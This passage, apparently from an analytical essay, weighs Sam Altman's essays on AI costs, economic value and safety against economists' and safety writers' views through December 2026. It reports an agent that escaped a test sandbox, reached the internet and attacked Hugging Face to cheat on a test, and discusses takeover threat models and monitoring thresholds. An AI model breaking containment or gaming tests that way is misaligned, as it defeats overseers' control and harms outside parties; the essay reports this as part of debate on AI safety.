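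The price of a given level of ability also falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that it falls by a factor of 75 a year at first and 4.7 a year two years later. For example, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

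Prices can fall because technology improves or because sellers accept thinner margins or losses. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes by looking at open-weight models, which sell with little markup because any company can run them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms.

Altman's most extravagant prediction, that anyone in 2035 should be able to command the intellectual capacity of everyone in 2025, seems to come from the tenfold annual fall in price. Over ten years, that rate compounds to a factor of ten billion, slightly more than the world's population. The result is extremely sensitive to the rate, since a fivefold annual fall gives only about ten million and Zhu's rate gives about 160. Roodman and Bye's evidence that the fall slows with age is another reason to doubt that prices will fall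 tenfold every year for ten years.

Customers' bills can rise even when token prices fall sharply, because a bill is the price per token multiplied by the tokens per task and the number of tasks. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the token price falls to a tenth but a slightly better result takes 100 times more inference, so the total cost rises tenfold. They found that running the best available model cost between 3 and 18 times more each year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and Ord guessed that a person would solve one for less than $5. Altman expects lower prices to bring "much more use", which would also increase the number of tasks.

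### From intelligence to value

Altman's claim about value turns diminishing returns into an argument for spending more. The scaling claim is that intelligence I = k log R, where R is resources and k is a constant, so R grows exponentially with I. If value V also grew exponentially with I, it would be proportional to some fixed power of R. Investment would be very attractive if that power were 2, since doubling the spending would quadruple the value, but a poor bet if it were one-half, since quadrupling the spending would only double the value. If V grows faster than *every* exponential in I, however, it must eventually outgrow every power of R and exceed the spending by any given margin.

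Super-exponential growth in value eventually overtakes exponential growth in spending, but an investor may run out of money first. Suppose that spending and value both start at 1, and that successive tenfold increases in spending multiply the value by 2, then 4, then 8, with the multiplier doubling each time. After five increases, spending is 100,000 and value is only 32,768. After six, spending is 1 million and value is about 2.1 million. An investor who ran out of money at the fifth step would have lost most of it, even though Altman's premise was true throughout. His premise concerns the long run, but he concludes that there is no reason for investment to stop "in the near future".

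"Intelligence" has no agreed unit, so the argument would be easier to test without the word. Together, the claims about scaling and value imply that value grows faster than any power of spending, which economists could check against company accounts and national statistics. Altman cites neither. In a podcast for The Times from about the same time, he said that one OpenAI feature, Deep Research, did about 5% of all tasks in the economy, but The AI Corner reports that he called this a "vibes based estimate".

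Although Ord is pessimistic about scaling, he allows that Altman could be right on this point, since financial returns might rise very quickly with quality even if quality rises slowly with spending. He adds that increasing returns would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. A system that could replace more than half of human labour would justify enormous spending.

Even then, the value might not go to the developer or its investors. Altman writes of "socioeconomic value", which includes everything that users and the public gain, while an investor receives only what the developer can charge. His claim about prices implies that a developer has about a year before a given level of AI sells for a tenth as much, and Roodman and Bye's figures for new abilities suggest much less time. Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that "we don't think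 much about transistors, or transistor companies". The public would benefit if AI's gains spread in the same way, but the comparison weakens the case for investing in an AI developer.

Investors have nonetheless behaved as he predicted. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about $97 billion on capital investment in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more cash than the five companies' operations bring in, so they increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and debt. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These figures show that investors expect large returns, but they aren't evidence that the returns will come.

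### Economists on growth and who gains

None of the economists below was replying to Altman, but their work on AI and growth bears on his premise. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a Hoover Institution talk, the Stanford economist Chad Jones discussed whether AI will speed up growth or bottlenecks will sharply limit it. A bottleneck is a necessary task that AI cannot do. If a project takes 100 hours and AI does 80 of them instantly, people still need 20 hours for the rest, so the project gets done five times faster however intelligent the AI is. Applied to Altman's essay, this means value levels off until AI can do some of the remaining work. His premise could still hold if AI eventually did all of it, including physical work.

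Slow adoption would delay the gains even where AI can do the work. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that factory owners had arranged their machines around large central engines and belts, and had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit of electricity. AI seems to be at an early stage of the same process. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They judged its effects on overall productivity and employment to be small so far, and attributed the recent rise in US productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

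The optimists think such figures don't reflect what is coming. The Harvard professor David Deming presented evidence to the Hoover Institution (2025) that generative AI had already raised US labour productivity, with more gains to follow. The economist Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that one can work backwards from the scale of AI investment to the productivity boom that would justify it, though she granted the investors might be mistaken. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalled that in 1998 the economist Paul Krugman expected the internet to matter no more than the fax machine, even though an IT-driven productivity boom was already under way. This precedent is a good reason not to judge a technology by its first few years, but since the internet did not bring growth faster than any exponential, it gives no reason to expect such growth from AI.

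The most recent estimate of AI's effect on output comes from Jason Furman, who was Barack Obama's chief economic adviser. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but this extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Imports explain almost all of the difference, because Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending went on foreign goods, chiefly computers, which add nothing to US output. Including the rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brings the effect to about 0.6%.

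Both figures measure the demand that the boom creates, which would be much the same even if the data centres turned out to be useless. Value in Altman's sense would appear as higher productivity, which Furman left out of the simulation. Furman believes that a small productivity gain has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". That gain is far smaller than the "astonishing" growth Altman expects, although a super-exponential curve can also look flat at the start, as the numerical example above does. Altman gives no date or rate, so his claim about value is compatible with almost any figure for 2026.

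Shareholders have gained most visibly so far. By Furman's count, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Smith disputes that the boom serves only the very rich, and cites research that found large gains to consumers from online shopping. Altman expects the benefits to spread as AI gets cheaper, but he concedes that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and may need early intervention. He floats a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI.

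## Safety writers' objections and the record to December 2026

In "Three Observations", Altman spends a paragraph on the balance of power between capital and labour but never mentions that people might lose control of AGI. Writers who worry about that risk had much the same complaint about his other essays. They mostly took his forecasts seriously, unlike the critics who dismissed the essays as hype, and were alarmed that he expected superintelligence so soon but said so little about its dangers.

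### What the essays say about danger

Heise's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reported Altman's argument in "The Intelligence Age" that the benefits of AI are so large that people owe it to themselves and the future to work out how to manage the risks. The only risks he names are disruption to jobs and a shortage of compute that would favour the rich and cause wars. Axios objected that he did not "even bother to counter" the fear, common among experts, that a superintelligent AI could turn against its creators. Even an admirer, the lawyer Ralph Losey, wrote in *Can AI Really Save the Future?* that Altman touches on the dangers only briefly.

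"Reflections" has two sentences on safety and a later mention of "great care". Altman writes that the best way to make AI safe is "by iteratively and gradually releasing it into the world", and that OpenAI should lead the world in research on safety and on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In "Three Observations" he says that OpenAI never wants to be reckless and that some safety limits will probably be unpopular. In the same sentence he argues for giving individuals more power over AI, because the other likely path he sees is authoritarian governments using it for mass surveillance.

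Altman was much blunter in 2015, before OpenAI existed. In a two-part blog post called "Machine intelligence", which a *Linkpost* on the forum LessWrong reproduces in full, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that a machine could kill everyone without being evil, because most goals could make use of resources that people need. It might get rid of people much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He had also learned as a student that programs often achieve the goal their designers set "in unpredicted ways".

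He wanted governments to regulate the technology, with a new agency doing so in America. Companies would show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection and get a person's approval for each round of the software's self-improvement. He was "not very optimistic" that these safeguards would prevent anything except accidents.

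The campaigner Andrea Miotti compared the 2015 warning with Altman's remark in "The Intelligence Age" that most jobs will change slowly. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the comparison in *AI #83* (2024). Altman gives no reasons in the essays for worrying less by then, though he might have had good ones. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #10* (2025) quotes a January 2025 Bloomberg interview in which Altman said he still had "roughly the same" view of the risks. He therefore probably said little about them because he chose to emphasize other things, not because his view had changed.

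### An unsolved problem

Mowshowitz complained that "The Intelligence Age" treats superintelligence as a "mere tool". A tool does nothing until somebody uses it, so all that matters is who has it and what it costs, which are the questions Altman addresses. Mowshowitz argues that people would not survive alongside smarter machines by default, because human life depends on many details of the physical world, and machines seeking resources would change those details unless someone had taken the right steps to prevent it.

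Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar case to Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025, though not in reply to the essays. He thinks AGI could arrive by 2029 and that a race between the United States and China could end in a takeover by misaligned AI. OpenAI was also losing safety researchers. Soon after "Reflections" came out, Mowshowitz's *AI #101* noted that another, Steven Adler, had quit. Altman attributes departures to the turnover that any company growing so fast would have. Mowshowitz agreed that some were unavoidable, but replied that growth did not explain why OpenAI had lost almost all of its senior safety researchers.

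Altman said more about alignment in June 2025, in *The Gentle Singularity*. The singularity is a supposed point at which AI changes the world faster than people can follow, and Altman argues that living through it will feel manageable. He proposes that developers first solve alignment, so that they can "robustly guarantee" that AI acts on what people collectively want over the long term. He then wants them to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

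Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that telling developers to solve alignment gives them a goal but no method. He also called the plan contradictory. Users cannot have the freedom Altman promises them if every AI acts on what humanity collectively wants, and if users direct their own superintelligences, it is hard to see who could guarantee the collective result. Altman answers that society should set "broad bounds" on what users may do. Laws already combine personal freedom with collective limits, so the two can be reconciled, but somebody must be strong enough to enforce the limits.

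Other safety writers disagreed about how well Altman had described the problem. His example of misaligned AI is a social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their long-term wishes. Eli Lifland thought this was misleading, because he was most worried that developers would be unable to align a superintelligence with any goal. Mowshowitz pointed out that a feed at least does what the company running it wants. Jeffrey Ladish thought Altman had the right target but was "wildly optimistic" about hitting it.

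### Gradual release

OpenAI argues for gradual release on the grounds that nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong with a new technology. If a developer releases each model as it is built, people discover the faults while the models are still fairly weak. The developer can then fix them, and governments and employers have time to adapt. A company that worked in secret for years would surprise the public with something very powerful. Altman told Bloomberg that, even for long-term risks, "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

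Mowshowitz accepts part of this. In January 2025 he guessed that gradual release had so far done more good than harm for safety, although it speeds up the race between companies and leaves many people unaware of how much is changing. He doubts that it can work for superintelligence, because he does not expect developers to align such systems mainly by reacting to faults in present ones, and because trial and error requires that people survive the errors. *AI #83* reports a related argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI, made in a separate dispute. He said that continuous progress does not imply successful alignment, since GPT-4 behaved strangely even though GPT-3 came before it.

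An incident in July 2026 gave both sides some evidence. OpenAI was using a sandbox, a closed environment, to test an agent powered by two of its models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the agent broke out, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, pointed out that the agent was pursuing a task people had given it and that OpenAI could still shut it down.

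That is some comfort, but Altman's 2015 warning applied even to machines that did not choose their own goals, because they might pursue an assigned goal by means nobody expected, as this agent did. OpenAI found the problem while it could still stop the agent, which supports the case for learning from weaker systems. However, it found the problem in an internal test rather than by releasing a product.

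### Who decides

Mowshowitz read "Reflections" as a statement that OpenAI was going to build superintelligence, and asked, "What are the rest of us going to do, or not do, about this?" His question would matter even if OpenAI were very careful, because everybody would bear the risk of a choice made by a few people at one company.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI hoped for "a global conversation" about how to govern AI and how to share its benefits and access to it. It also listed restraints on itself: a cap on shareholders' returns, a nonprofit that could override commercial interests, and a Charter clause about assisting other organisations instead of racing them in the late stages of AGI development. Investors soon put pressure on some of these restraints. Under the March 2025 terms, SoftBank could halve its $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end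 of the year. Altman writes in "Reflections" that OpenAI "cannot be a normal company", to which Mowshowitz replied that Altman was trying to turn it into one.

Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* makes the more extreme charge that even the future Altman hopes for would end the human species. It quotes a 2017 post in which he guessed that people might serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. But Altman also offered a second possibility, a union of people and machines, which gave the post its title, "The Merge". That union would count as extinction only if the merged beings were no longer human.

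### Agents at work

The dates for several of Altman's forecasts have now passed. In "Reflections" he wrote that in 2025 the first agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". A month later, in "Three Observations", he described such an agent, which would eventually be able to do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and be "surprisingly bad" at some things, but a company might have a thousand or a million of them.

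In "The Gentle Singularity" Altman said that agents capable of "real cognitive work" had arrived, but he did not repeat the claim about companies' output. That part of the forecast failed for the economy as a whole. The 2026 Federal Reserve staff paper found that most firms still made little or no use of AI. However, Altman wrote "may" and did not say how many companies he meant, so a handful of software firms might satisfy the forecast.

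Altman's later remarks also suggest that 2025 was too early. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he pointed to start-ups in which two or three founders direct an enormous fleet of agents, and said that such companies had not been possible at that scale even a year earlier (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

In June 2025, Altman wrote that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive with AI. The economist Robin Hanson asked why their wages had not risen by as much. Mowshowitz answered that wages are slow to adjust and do not track technical output directly. That is a fair reply to Hanson, but Altman's figure still relies on scientists' own reports of their productivity.

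### New discoveries

Altman's next forecast was much more accurate. He wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". Mowshowitz called this bold, depending on what counted as a novel insight. The year's results in mathematics qualify as novel insights.

In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported. The problem is whether the equations for the flow of liquids and gases always have smooth solutions, and it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Altman said he had not expected the result so soon. In November Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Platformer also reported that an employee with no formal mathematical training had set an unreleased Anthropic model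 to work on a related problem, telling it to believe in itself, and that the model had made substantial progress.

These results support the safety writers' decision to take Altman's timetable seriously. They are much weaker evidence about the danger, because people can check a mathematical proof before they rely on it but can't do the same with an agent operating freely on the internet.

Altman forecast that robots "that can do tasks in the real world" might arrive in 2027. He presumably meant robots that can handle many kinds of work in ordinary surroundings, since the robots that were welding cars decades ago already fit his literal wording. The forecast period runs to the end of 2027.

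### Altman's change of tone

Altman talked about danger more often after "The Gentle Singularity", though not consistently. In July 2025 he said of AI that "no one knows what happens next" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*). That October, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he explained why he worried more about AI influencing people by accident than about a deliberate takeover.

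Commentators had also pressed Altman to say which policies he favoured. He promised in "The Gentle Singularity" that a richer world could consider new ones, and the journalist Matt Yglesias wished he would name them. OpenAI named some in April 2026, in a 13-page paper that proposed rethinking policies from taxes to the length of the working day. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that some critics dismissed the paper as cover for "regulatory nihilism".

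In late July 2026, within days of the Hugging Face attack, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and that he expected superintelligence to be "hugely positive". But by September he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that any honest observer would "feel the weight of responsibility". He told Fortune that the sandbox escape was OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. He also said that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that it was aligned with what people intended and that they could control and monitor it.

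This was a large change from "ship product and learn", under which a developer gathers evidence of safety from customers after release. A safety case requires that evidence before release, and some of it before training. In October Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that run AI).

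On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control of the future. Altman and Brockman also said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox.

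A week later, on the podcast of 6 December, Altman discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the same. In "The Gentle Singularity" he had welcomed a "larval version" of it as a way to do a decade's research in a year or a month. Now he said his confidence was "not super-high" that "nothing goes wrong for people" if developers let it run fully. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes him as wanting "common limits about how fast and how far" it could go. He called himself a natural-born accelerationist who had reached this conclusion with regret.

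On the same podcast he said the San Francisco crowd was right "that we are on the eve of the singularity". This contradicted his earlier statements, since he had written in June 2025 that humanity was "past the event horizon" and in July 2026 had placed it inside the singularity. The word has no agreed threshold, and his uses of it are better evidence of his mood than of AI's progress.

### What he has conceded

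Altman has conceded a good deal. If he is not confident that self-improving AI would go well, he does not regard alignment as solved. By requiring proof of safeguards at each threshold, he admits that learning from released products is not enough. By asking for common rules, he also accepts that OpenAI should not settle the matter alone, although accounts differ on who would make the rules. Stanciuc reported that Altman wants the AI companies to agree on limits, while Sanders wrote that governments would have to impose them. Some of this is close to Altman's 2015 suggestion that a person should approve each round of self-improvement.

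He has not accepted that OpenAI should give up building superintelligence. He told the podcast's hosts that the cap need not be "a forever limit because I think people will get smarter". His proposal also suits OpenAI commercially. He and Brockman argue, correctly, that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, but rules that slowed everybody would also help the leading companies stay ahead.

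The November post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it or what would happen to those that did not. It suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Perplexity is another way of expressing the test loss in the scaling laws, so it has the same weakness as a measure of intelligence. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in ability if one has better tools or more time to reason. OpenAI's post partly allows for this by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But whether they can is a judgement that each company could make about its own models under the current proposal.
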